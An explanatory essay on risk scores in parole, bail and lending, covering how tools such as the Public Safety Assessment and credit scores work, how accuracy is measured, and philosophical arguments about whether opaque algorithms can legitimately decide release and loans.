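# Opaque algorithms and authority over prisoner release and loans

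## Release and loan decisions, and what it means to hand them to an algorithm

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates how likely that person is to commit another crime, miss a court date or fail to repay a loan. Judges, parole boards and lenders consult such scores when they decide whom to release and whom to lend to, and some institutions let the score alone decide. The people affected often cannot tell how the system reached its result. Law, statistics and philosophy all bear on whether such a system can justly hold authority over someone's freedom or finances, and the answer may well differ between prisoner release and lending.

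In release and loan decisions, an algorithm is any fixed procedure for turning facts into a score. Often it just adds up points.

### Parole, bail and consumer credit

Parole is release from prison before the end of a sentence, under supervision. A parole board decides, usually from a file that covers the offence, the criminal record, conduct in prison and plans for housing and work, and often after a short interview. A refusal can keep the prisoner in prison for years longer. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) argues that boards with this much power over people's lives need regular procedures, and reports that a majority have adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk tools.

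Bail comes much earlier, shortly after arrest, when the law still presumes the person innocent. A judge chooses between release on a promise to return, release under supervision, a demand for money, and jail until trial. The judge can have very little information. In the Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Triage Score*, judges made the first decision from an online file, with no hearing and nobody to speak for the defendant. Apart from any risk score, the file held the charges, a paragraph or two sworn by the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up. An article titled *Public safety assessment* links jail before trial to a higher likelihood of conviction, longer terms of incarceration and damage to families. Some of that link is probably not causal, since judges tend to detain people who face stronger cases.

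A consumer lender decides what to do with its own money. It relies mostly on the application and the applicant's credit record. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), that record lists loans and balances, late payments, unpaid bills sent to collectors, bankruptcies and recent requests for credit. It leaves out race, sex and religion, and it is often incomplete because no law requires creditors to report. An applicant with a poor score may lose the chance to buy a car or a home, or may pay a higher interest rate. A prisoner has only one parole board, while a refused borrower can at least try another lender, though that lender will probably use the same record.

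### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool with a published formula, so an outsider can trace every step from the facts to the decision. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the programme that helps courts implement it.

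The tool uses nine inputs: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use employment, housing or family ties. It computes two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

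Consider a man of 30 whom police arrest for shoplifting. He has a charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give this result:

| Recorded fact | Points, failure to appear | Points, new arrest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age 30 | not used | 0 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
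| One earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total points | 4 | 5 |
| Score on the 1–6 scale | 4 | 4 |

He gets no violence flag. If he had been 22, his age would have added two points to the new-arrest column and raised that score to 5.

To set the points, model builders take past cases with known outcomes and fit a logistic regression, a formula that treats the logarithm of the odds of the outcome as a weighted sum of the facts of the case. They then round the weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools in the courts, that the PSA's weights appear to come from this procedure. Credit scores are built in much the same way. A model builder might split the share of a credit limit in use into ranges (below 50 percent, 50 to 90, above 90) and assign points to each range. The score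 is the sum of the points for all the characteristics, which the Federal Reserve said typically number eight to fifteen.

The scores alone don't determine what a judge should do with a defendant, so local officials write a table, the Release Conditions Matrix, that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. In the undated table in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a man who scores 4 and 4 is at Risk Level IV of five and is released with intensive supervision, which means two meetings and two phone calls a month. In Calaveras County, California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the same man on the lowest of three levels, with reminders of his court dates and the conditions that statute imposes on everybody. The Calaveras table also lists the odds for his scores, which are a 73 percent chance of appearing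 in court and a 68 percent chance of avoiding a new arrest. Officials there evidently accept a 32 percent chance of a new arrest without requiring even monthly phone calls.

So two courts can agree on all the facts and the score and still treat the man differently. The estimates behind each table are also rougher than the printed percentages suggest, at least at first. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a place adopting the tool does not yet know how often its own residents succeed at each score, and suggests borrowing figures from the places where the developers built and tested it.

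### Where to put the threshold

A threshold is the score at which the decision changes from yes to no. For a lender, arithmetic can fix it. Suppose a repaid loan earns 100 and a default costs 900, and let *p* be the chance of default. The expected profit on the loan is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p* = 100 − 1,000*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 10 percent. More generally, the break-even chance of default equals the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. A lender that charges more interest and earns 300 on a repaid loan can accept applicants up to 300/1,200, or 25 percent, if the loss on a default stays at 900.

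This helps explain why, as the Federal Reserve observed, there is no universal cut-off and each lender picks one to suit its business strategy. Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, reported that about 40 percent of new accounts went seriously bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those scoring 760 or above. The lender in the example would set its cut-off somewhere between those scores. Its calculation includes only its own money, not what a refused applicant loses.

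The same algebra applies to release, but a court would have to put one number on the harm of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble and another on the harm of a crime that a released person would commit. If the two harms are equal, the threshold for detention is a 50 percent chance of reoffending. If the crime is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as letting a theft happen would release anyone whose chance of reoffending is below about 67 percent. These weights can't be found in any accounts or learned from data on past defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter", which seems clearly true of release decisions.

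A risk score estimates what a person will do if the court does not intervene but, as Imai and colleagues stress, it does not estimate how much bail or supervision would change that. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, and cash bail might make matters worse for others. The case for intervening can therefore be quite different for two people with the same score.

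### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a tool labels 300 of 1,000 people as high risk. A court releases all 1,000, so everyone's later conduct is known, and police rearrest 200 of them.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled high risk | 120 | 180 |
| Labelled low risk | 80 | 620 |

The 180 people in the top right cell are false positives, people the tool labelled high risk who did not reoffend. The 80 in the bottom left are false negatives, who reoffended despite a low-risk label. If everyone labelled high risk were jailed, the false positives would lose their liberty, and other people would become victims of the false negatives' crimes. Lowering the threshold for a high-risk label produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

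The share of correct labels is a poor measure of a tool's usefulness. This tool labels 740 out of 1,000 people correctly, or 74 percent. A useless rule that called everybody low risk would get 80 percent right.

Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on any one threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The imaginary tool above scores about 0.69, which is typical of real tools. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. At an AUC of 0.69, the model ranks roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

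A model can rank people well and still give the wrong probabilities. If a modeller halved every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every estimate would become wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual rates, so about 10 percent of the people scored at 10 percent should have the outcome. The threshold calculations above work only with calibrated probabilities, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that very few validation studies report calibration, which is a real weakness in the evidence.

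Results also vary from place to place. In *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), Policy Research Associates found that the PSA's new-arrest score had fair validity in the South Dakota county, but that the failure-to-appear score did not distinguish people more likely to miss court from those less likely to. Both scores worked better for white people than for Native Americans. A court there would do better to rely on these local figures than on the statement by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research that the tool predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups.

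### Origins

Parole prediction was first used officially in Illinois, after a scandal. In 1926 escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden, and police who searched the office found letters showing that officials had been selling paroles for cash and favours. As Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, the governor appointed a commission, and the sociologist Ernest Burgess contributed a prediction method to its 1928 report. Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 parolees by 21 factors and gave a man one point for each category he fell into that had a below-average violation rate. In the resulting table, reprinted in Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), 1.5 percent of the 68 men with 16 points or more violated parole, compared with 76 percent of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points. One of the factors was "social type", with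 values such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well", and Stevenson and Cox argue that the tool carried over the eugenic idea of ranking people from normal to incorrigible. Illinois prisons began using it in 1933. Such tables quickly became outdated, and men paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated less often at every score than the state's 1938 table had projected.

Lenders developed scoring separately. Kiviat (2019) describes early points systems in which professionals earned more points than labourers and home owners more than renters, and the company lent to anyone whose total passed a set mark. Historians usually name David Durand's 1941 study of instalment loans as the first statistical treatment of lending decisions. Credit scoring proper began in the late 1950s at large retail stores and finance companies, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks and card issuers relied on it.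 Each of those models was fitted to one lender's customers. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* reports that FICO released its first "universal" score, which any lender could buy, in 1989.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a decision means giving an algorithm part or all of it, and institutions differ widely in how much they give. The mildest form is advice. For example, the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the score to judges as "an additional tool" and leaves the decision to their discretion.

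A default goes further, because it takes effect unless someone departs from it. The Release Conditions Matrix is a default: its conditions are "presumptive", a starting point that the judge may leave when the case calls for it. The guide to the matrix insists that these are not recommendations, yet it also advises courts to limit the kinds of case in which judges make exceptions. It keeps jail out of the table altogether, on the ground that detention is a legal question for a judge after a hearing. (New Orleans does include a top level, but what it triggers is a detention hearing.)

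A score can also work as a veto, as with Louisiana's TIGER score, which can bar a prisoner from parole regardless of the board's view. Or it can determine the decision by itself. The Federal Reserve distinguished "judgmental" lending, in which a loan officer decides, from credit-scoring systems, in which the decision follows mechanically from the model. Lenders have a strong reason to prefer credit scoring, since scoring a few million applications costs little more than scoring a few hundred. But a loan officer who reads the file may notice an error in the credit record that a scoring model would include in its calculation.

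These grades describe the formal rules, which may differ from practice. A hurried official may follow an algorithm's advice every time, so that the algorithm effectively makes the decision. But in trials of the PSA, judges often set cash bail when the tool recommended release.

### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it reaches its output. One cause is secrecy. Equivant, which sells the COMPAS risk tool to American courts, publishes little about how the tool works. Lenders also disclose little about their in-house models, and Fair Isaac only partly discloses how it calculates the better-known FICO score. It has said that payment history supplies about 35 percent of the score's predictive accuracy and indebtedness about 30 percent. From this a borrower can learn roughly what matters but cannot recompute the score.

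Complexity can also make an algorithm opaque. A random forest, for instance, combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the person. Even if its owner published every tree, a reader would struggle to say why a particular prisoner was rated high risk.

The remaining cause is that nobody explains the result to the person, even where the formula is public and short. To prevent this, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) requires every PSA report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors along with the three scores. It also forbids staff to add up the points by hand, to avoid mistakes, though anyone with the published tables could check the sum. A defendant who never receives the report, or receives it after the judge has ruled, is in much the same position as one scored by a secret formula.

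In criminal justice, complexity appears to be the least common of these causes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most current risk tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a computer searches for the best-fitting model with few limits on its form. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning tool in use, a random forest at the Pennsylvania parole board. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, which critics often present as the typical black box, suggest that it is close to a weighted sum. Equivant could remove much of its opacity by publishing the weights, but prisoners would understand little more if the Pennsylvania board published its entire model.

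## What would justify an algorithm's authority

A parole board that lets a risk score determine its decisions passes some of its power to the people who built the model and chose the threshold. Having that power doesn't give them the right to use it, and philosophers disagree about what could. Some think accuracy is enough. Others require that the public can inspect the system, that the affected person can understand it, or that someone can show each decision is correct.

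Two imaginary cases help to compare these views. Reed has served eleven years for armed robbery. The parole board has read the file, interviewed Reed and wants to grant parole, but state rules forbid it to release anyone whom a random forest model rates as high risk, and the model rates Reed as high risk. Ellis wants to borrow $12,000 for a car. A bank's machine-learning model puts Ellis's chance of default at 13 percent, the bank's threshold is 10 percent, and its software sends a refusal within seconds. Reed and Ellis are told only the result. In this example, both models also made fewer mistakes on past cases than the people who used to decide. Real tools may not be that accurate, but the assumption helps to test whether opacity matters even when an algorithm is more accurate than people.

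### Reliability

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority best supports giving authority to an accurate algorithm. It holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. A mountain guide has authority over a hiker if the hiker is more likely to get down safely by obeying the guide than by working out a route alone. The guide's order then replaces the hiker's own judgement about the route, so the hiker doesn't treat it as one more opinion to weigh. The philosopher of science Juan Durán defends a related view about belief. He argues that a user can have good grounds to believe an algorithm's output simply because the algorithm is reliable enough, without knowing how it works.

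Applied to Reed, the argument runs:

1. The board should release prisoners who would stay out of trouble and keep those who would commit serious crimes.
2. The board makes fewer mistakes about this by following the score than by using its own judgement.
3. Anyone who makes fewer mistakes by following a source should treat that source as binding.

It would follow that the board should treat the score as binding, whether or not anybody understands it.

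A model can make fewer mistakes than the board and still do more harm, though. Suppose that, for every 1,000 prisoners, the board acting alone would wrongly detain 150 and wrongly release 150, while the model would wrongly detain 190 and wrongly release 60. The model would make 250 mistakes and the board 300. But anyone who thinks a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release should prefer the board, because its weighted total is 600 and the model's is 630. So the claim that the board does better by following the score depends on how the two harms are weighted, just as the threshold does, and the model's builders have no special standing to choose that weighting.

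In Raz's account, authority serves the person who receives its directives, which here is the board. Like the hiker, the board gets help in reaching a goal, but Reed does not. One could argue that Reed has a duty not to endanger others and would fulfil it more reliably by staying in prison whenever the model predicts a crime, but that argument would also let any stranger with a good enough forecast lock Reed up. Something other than accuracy must explain why the state may do this when a stranger may not.

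In Ellis's case, "doing better" means that the bank loses less money. Ellis gains nothing from that unless the loan would have ended in default. But the bank is deciding what to do with its own money, so it needs only the freedom to refuse the loan, not authority over Ellis, and a reliable forecast is a good enough reason to refuse.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that competence alone doesn't give anyone the right to exercise power. Citizens have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. A common reply is that accuracy should take priority when the stakes are high, since patients sensibly choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has features that many uses of algorithms lack: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their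 doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Reed and the state don't want the same thing, or at least Reed can't assume they do. Ellis and the bank both lose from a default, but if the bank refuses a loan that Ellis would have repaid, it gives up only a modest profit, while Ellis goes without a car.

Accuracy is still required. If the model led to worse decisions than the board's, by a defensible weighting of the harms, the state would have no reason to impose it on Reed.

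### Publicity

Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects when they cannot do the same in return. Algorithms can concentrate it. No single judge could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, but the head of a company that sells a risk tool can do so by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. The argument that follows from this has roughly these steps:

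1. Except where the stakes are overwhelming, people may exercise power over others only if they follow proper procedures and the community has authorised them.
2. A community can enforce those procedures, and give or withdraw its authorisation, only if it can find out how its officials use their power.
3. When officials rely on a computational system, the community can find this out only if they can explain the system.

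Officials who use a system that they cannot explain therefore lack legitimate authority, even if every decision is a good one.

To support the step about finding out, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up a wrapper you didn't drop. The stranger may be a constable, but nobody can show it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. The example makes a good case that people must be able to check who holds authority, but it is less clear that they must understand every tool the authorities use. For example, a driver can check that a police officer is genuine without knowing how a breathalyser works.

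The system needs explaining because citizens would want to check particular things about it. They would want to know which rule officials applied and whether they had the right to apply it, what evidence the model builders used, and who made and authorised the design choices. They would also want to know whether the result would change if a fact that should be irrelevant, such as race, were different, and whether a tiny change in the data would reverse it. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which automatically sent debt notices to people on welfare, shows that such checks can reveal serious errors. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, and nothing while claiming benefits in the other half, would appear to have earned 1,000 a fortnight throughout and so to have claimed dishonestly. People could see the error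 without studying the code. Vredenburgh (2022) points out in *The Right to Explanation* that once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken notices without a detailed account of their own case.

On Lazar's view, officials owe these answers mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected. The answers have to be clear enough for a reasonably competent citizen, and they can describe the whole decision system instead of each decision. If openness would help people cheat, officials can give the answers in confidence to the public's representatives, as a military does with its secrets.

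This makes publicity easier to satisfy than it first appears. Suppose Reed's state publishes the outcome the model predicts, the data behind it, its error rates, the threshold and the name of the official who approved it. Suppose it also lets independent auditors run test cases. A citizen could then judge whether the state is using its power properly, even though nobody has read the hundreds of trees in the random forest. Lazar accepts that explanations of this kind are already technically possible.

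Lazar expresses the remaining discomfort by comparing two people who make the same successful choices, one by following a horoscope and the other by understanding the reasons. The first seems less self-determining, and a community that relies on models nobody understands would be less self-governing in the same way. But the comparison is persuasive largely because the horoscope succeeds by chance. A community that has tested a model thoroughly and can stop using it seems closer to a patient who takes a well-tested drug. The community gives up some understanding, but perhaps not much control.

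Another argument applies only to public bodies. A parole board gets its powers from a legislature, so its decisions are democratically legitimate only if they serve the legislature's aims, rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and are open to the person affected and others with a stake. Suppose that under the statute, Reed's release depends on whether it would endanger the public, but the model predicts any new arrest, including one for shoplifting. The state then has to show why a prediction of arrest also answers whether Reed's release would endanger the public. High accuracy in predicting arrests does not show this.

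Some who make this argument also object that a model's reasons are only statistical, since Reed's resemblance to past prisoners who reoffended is a fact about a group. That complaint seems weaker, because a board member who worries that Reed has no job lined up is also generalising from other prisoners, usually from fewer of them and with less care. The better complaint is that the board member, unlike the model, can mention the job and hear Reed's answer.

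Publicity leaves one gap. The state could satisfy every citizen and auditor and still tell Reed nothing.

### What the individual is owed

Vredenburgh argues that people in Reed's position have a right to an explanation of their own. Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. A limit counts as a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, being able to plan one's conduct around them, and being able to get mistakes corrected. It matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and in which others hold power over them, and opaque rules threaten it directly.

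To dispute a decision, people need to know the rule and why the decision-maker thinks it is appropriate. Without that information, they may have no evidence that the decision was unfair. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. Each application included a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have that kind of help, and a colour alone would not show them that anything was wrong. Ellis's 13 percent would not show this either.

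Vredenburgh asks for a fairly modest explanation, consisting of a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons for them, and general information about what causes the outcomes they reward, such as repaying a loan. Decision-makers do not have to trace how the software processed a particular file, but they must provide experts free of charge, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers, because few people have the time or training to use even a simple explanation on their own.

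Vaassen (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, based on the value of shaping one's own life. In the main example, a government selects all its employees with a system called GOV-1. The system is fair, no other method picks better candidates, and a rejected applicant can ask for a review by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government job can't tell whether to study for higher grades or join an exchange programme, and so can't weigh that ambition against starting a family or learning the sitar. Because the system in the example has no other fault, the harm comes from its opacity alone.

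Under Vaassen's proposed remedy, people need to know which changes in their circumstances would reliably change the result, but no one needs to read the model's internals. It is worth telling them about patterns that hold for nearly every applicant, but not about minor effects that appear only for one narrow group.

How much an explanation helps Reed depends on what the model uses. If it uses convictions from fifteen years ago and age at first arrest, Reed can't change any of them, and an explanation would show no way to earn release. If it counts completed courses and conduct in prison, an explanation could have helped a great deal in Reed's first year but helps less in the eleventh. Ellis is better placed, since a borrower can pay down a credit card within months. So the argument from planning is often stronger for loans than for parole.

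When the aim is to correct mistakes, the argument is at least as strong for parole as for loans. Reed's file may contain another person's conviction, and Ellis's may contain another person's unpaid bill. Both applicants need to see the recorded facts to find out. An uncorrected mistake could keep Reed in prison for years longer.

One objection to publishing the criteria is that once prisoners know that attending a course lowers their risk score, some will attend without learning anything, and attendance will then predict reoffending less well. Vredenburgh would tell people what causes good outcomes so that they direct their efforts there, but this won't stop prisoners from attending without learning. Vaassen adds that people with money and connections may be the quickest to use published criteria, and accepts that other goods can sometimes outweigh transparency.

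Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that telling people how to get a better decision can give the state more power over their private lives. Suppose a child-protection agency uses an algorithm and tells parents that they can keep their child if they stop drinking, start mental health treatment and move house. The parents now know how to keep their child, but they cannot question the advice or safely ignore it. Reed would be in much the same position if he were told that he needed new friends to get parole. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public by standards that citizens have settled politically. Citizens could then challenge the standards together, but this would not reveal a false entry in Reed's file, so it seems better as an addition to individual explanations than as a replacement.

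In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Even Vredenburgh allows the duty to explain to vary. If much is at stake and a decision imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, decision-makers may not use a procedure that leaves people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. If the decision hands out benefits, a more abstract explanation can be enough. Parole is hard to classify. A state can describe it as a benefit, because Reed's sentence already permits detention until it ends. But the board's refusal keeps Reed in a cell next year, and it would be strange if the state could reduce its duties by choosing a different word. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, noting that American law requires reasons for every refusal.

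### Justification without transparency

An explanation of how a system reached its output may not justify the decision, because a justification must show why the decision is correct. For example, a school might admit the right pupil because a clerk misread a form, and a full account of the clerk's mistake would not show why the pupil deserved the place.

Some philosophers conclude that people who demand transparent algorithms are asking for the wrong thing. Their argument goes like this:

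1. People want to see how an algorithm works so that they can check its fairness, challenge its decisions, plan around it and judge whether to trust it.
2. For each of these purposes, they need to know whether and why a decision is correct.
3. An algorithm's workings seldom reveal this, because most models rely on proxies.

Institutions should therefore provide justifications, which a second program trained on the relevant subject matter and on ethics might write. If the justifications are good, an opaque model needs no further transparency.

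The claim about proxies is persuasive. One American health system allocated extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. At the same predicted cost, black patients were considerably sicker than white ones. Investigators knew how the model calculated cost, but they still had to decide whether care should go to the patients who need it most or those who would benefit most, and whether cost was a fair proxy for either.

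Reed's hearing shows why a justification has to be more than a record of reliability. Suppose a psychiatrist with an excellent record of predicting reoffending tells the board that Reed is dangerous. If the board refuses parole, Reed and Reed's family will want to know how Reed could still be dangerous after eleven years. The psychiatrist's record doesn't explain that. If the board releases Reed, the public may want to know how an armed robber could now be safe. An explanation of the random forest would show which variables moved the score, but not what those variables have to do with danger.

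Reasons can matter even when they come from the less reliable of two models. If one model is right 99 percent of the time but gives no reasons, and another is right 80 percent of the time and gives them, one should usually follow the first when they disagree. Someone who cares only about reliability might conclude that reasons are unnecessary. But if the second model's reason is that Reed had a stroke last year and can no longer walk, the case may well be among the 1 percent that the first model gets wrong.

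Whether a model that gives reasons should overrule a more accurate silent one depends on how reliably people can reject its bad reasons. Suppose the silent model is right 99 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, their mistakes are independent, and each decision has two possible answers. In 10,000 cases they will disagree 2,060 times, and the silent model will be right in 1,980 of those and the weaker model in 80. If a person checking the reasons accepts 90 percent of the good ones (72 cases) and 2 percent of the bad ones (about 40), the weaker model is right in nearly two-thirds of the cases where its reasons pass. If the checker accepts 10 percent of the bad ones (198 cases), the weaker model is right in only about a quarter. Following the weaker model when its reasons pass improves accuracy only if the checker accepts fewer than about 3.6 percent of the bad reasons.

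That standard is demanding, but risk tools are far less than 99 percent reliable. If the silent model is right 70 percent of the time and the model that gives reasons is right 65 percent of the time, a checker could accept as many as 71 percent of the bad reasons and still do better than the silent model by following the recommendations whose reasons pass. Reasons are most valuable when accuracy is mediocre, as it usually is in parole.

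A program built to justify every decision may produce plausible reasons for wrong ones. Those who favour justification accept this risk, but argue that institutions should also pursue reliability. They add that a defence of a wrong decision will tend to contain a false statement or a bad inference, and that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning than in their own. An expert with time to spare may find such mistakes, but a board member with a dozen files to finish in a morning is less likely to notice them.

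Some misleading reasons also can't be detected by examining a single case, however closely. Suppose a bank's model refuses black applicants with credit scores below 720 but white applicants only below 660. A black applicant with a score of 680 is told that the bank requires 720. The reason looks sound because a cautious lender could reasonably require 720, but it conceals discrimination. Defenders of justification would catch this by regularly comparing the reasons given to different applicants, without examining how the model works. This would probably work at a large bank with thousands of similar applicants, but it is harder at a parole board that hears a few hundred very different cases a year.

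Lazar objects that a justification for the decision leaves out other relevant questions, namely how the officials reached the decision and whether they had the authority to make it. People may also need an explanation most when a decision has no justification.

Institutions that want to hand over the whole decision face a further problem, because the case for justification without transparency assumes that the algorithm only recommends and that a human reads the reasons and decides. The human can then adopt those reasons, so it matters less that the model reached its output in some other way. In Reed's case, the score is a veto, and it blocked release even though the board wanted to release Reed. If a program writes a justification afterwards, that justification might still help Reed see whether the outcome was correct, but neither the board nor anyone else made the decision for the reasons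 it contains.

### Are human deciders any less opaque?

All these demands face the objection that people are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to too high a standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022) reports that psychologists have found the same mistake in the general public. In one experiment, researchers asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other picture. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A parole board member who cites a prisoner's "attitude" to explain a refusal may know no more about what really caused the decision.

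People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, and courts do not ask judges to explain their rulings by describing their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should take the same form instead of describing the software's internal structure. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli adds that such an explanation must track how the system behaves, so an appealing explanation that fails to predict the next decision would not count.

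The objection works against anyone who insists on seeing every weight in a model, but it is weaker against the arguments above. Lazar wants explanations of procedures, evidence, rules and authorisation, which a parole board can give without any insight into its members' minds. Vaassen's requirement also applies equally to people and algorithms. A prisoner who cannot find out the criteria for release has the same complaint whether the decision comes from five board members or a random forest.

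*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues that human reasons also influence later decisions, unlike the explanations attached to algorithms. When people state a reason, they often commit themselves to it and try to act accordingly. A board member who tells Reed "we refused because you have nowhere to live" will feel some pressure to grant parole when Reed comes back with a lease, even if the original motive was a vague dislike. The stated reason may therefore be a fair guide to the member's later decisions even if it was inaccurate about the first one. A program that generates explanations for a random forest does not change how the forest treats the next case.

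Peters claims only that this makes people more transparent in some cases. That happens only when they give reasons specific enough to bind them, and a form letter saying that release "would not serve the public interest" commits the board to nothing. An institution could also make the commitment on an algorithm's behalf. If a bank tells Ellis that it refused the loan because of high card balances, it could promise to approve the loan once Ellis has paid them down, provided nothing else has changed. The explanation would then bind the bank, however the model works internally.

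Another reason to be stricter with algorithms, unrelated to minds, is how far their errors reach. A faulty model skews every case in the same direction everywhere it is used, while a prejudiced board member affects only the cases that come before one board. Opaque human deciders should probably have to give better reasons too, especially since pointing to a board that gives none is a poor argument against an algorithm.

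### What the state and a lender each have to show

A bank might object that these requirements apply only to governments, since it lends its own money and Ellis can borrow elsewhere. Lazar partly agrees, and distinguishes power exercised in the community's name, on its behalf and by its leave. A parole board acts in the name of the citizens, who share responsibility for what it does to Reed. An ordinary lender acts only by the community's leave. It must be able to show that it has permission to operate as it does, but full procedural standards may not apply. A company that takes over something the state would otherwise do, such as enforcing copyright online, acts on the community's behalf and must meet nearly the same standards as the state. The same would presumably be true of a bank that ran a public loan scheme.

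Ellis is free to leave, but how much that reduces the bank's duties depends on the alternatives. Writing about digital platforms, Lazar argues that consent matters morally only if people have a reasonable alternative to giving it. Vredenburgh counts private institutions as unavoidable when they distribute goods that people need for a fair start in life. Vredenburgh also suggests that detailed explanations would matter less in a society where lenders had to use several different scoring models.

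Variety among lenders can make a very large difference. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses a good borrower 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse Ellis is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 percent. If all five use the same score and the same threshold, the chance is still 20 percent. Five refusals then amount to one decision, and Ellis gains very little from being able to choose between lenders. Real lenders fall in between, since they set their own thresholds but use much the same credit records. So competition excuses a lender from some duties, but not from correcting a record that every other bank will also use to judge Ellis.

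Reed has no alternative. The state also holds Reed by force, whereas Ellis's bank only declines to help. These differences support the following standard, which applies the same four tests to both deciders but requires them to show different things.

| Test | Parole board | Lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The score leads to less harm than the board's own judgement, on a weighting of harms that elected officials have defended in public | The score predicts repayment well; the lender may choose its own threshold |
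| Publicity | Citizens can see what the model predicts, its data, its error rates and who approved it | A regulator can see the same things, in confidence if necessary |
| Information for the person | The recorded facts, the rule that produced the result, and free help in disputing both | The recorded facts and the main reasons, in terms the applicant can act on |
| Justification | An official can say why it is correct to keep this prisoner in prison, and accepts responsibility for that reason | The lender can give a reason related to credit, and applies it to everyone alike |

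Ellis's bank could pass with moderate changes. It would have to send Ellis the recorded facts and the main reasons, and open its model to a regulator who compares how it treats different groups, but it could keep the automatic refusal. Reed's state would have to change more. Publishing the model's data and error rates would satisfy the test of publicity, and a caseworker could explain the file to Reed. But as long as the score works as a veto, the only officials who have considered Reed's case believe Reed should be released, and none of them can honestly say why Reed should stay in prison.

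## Why people resist decisions they cannot explain

People may reject an algorithm even when a parole board or a bank has good reason to use it. Psychologists usually study this resistance by letting people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. Their results suggest that opacity alone puts off fewer people than one might expect, since many participants will rely on a model they know almost nothing about. They tend to turn against it after seeing it make mistakes, and they object strongly when it makes a grave decision about another person.

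In most of these experiments, participants play either an onlooker or an official who uses a forecast, and no one's own loan or freedom depends on the result. Someone who would bet a few dollars on a model might still refuse to let it decide when they leave prison.

### Mistakes that people see

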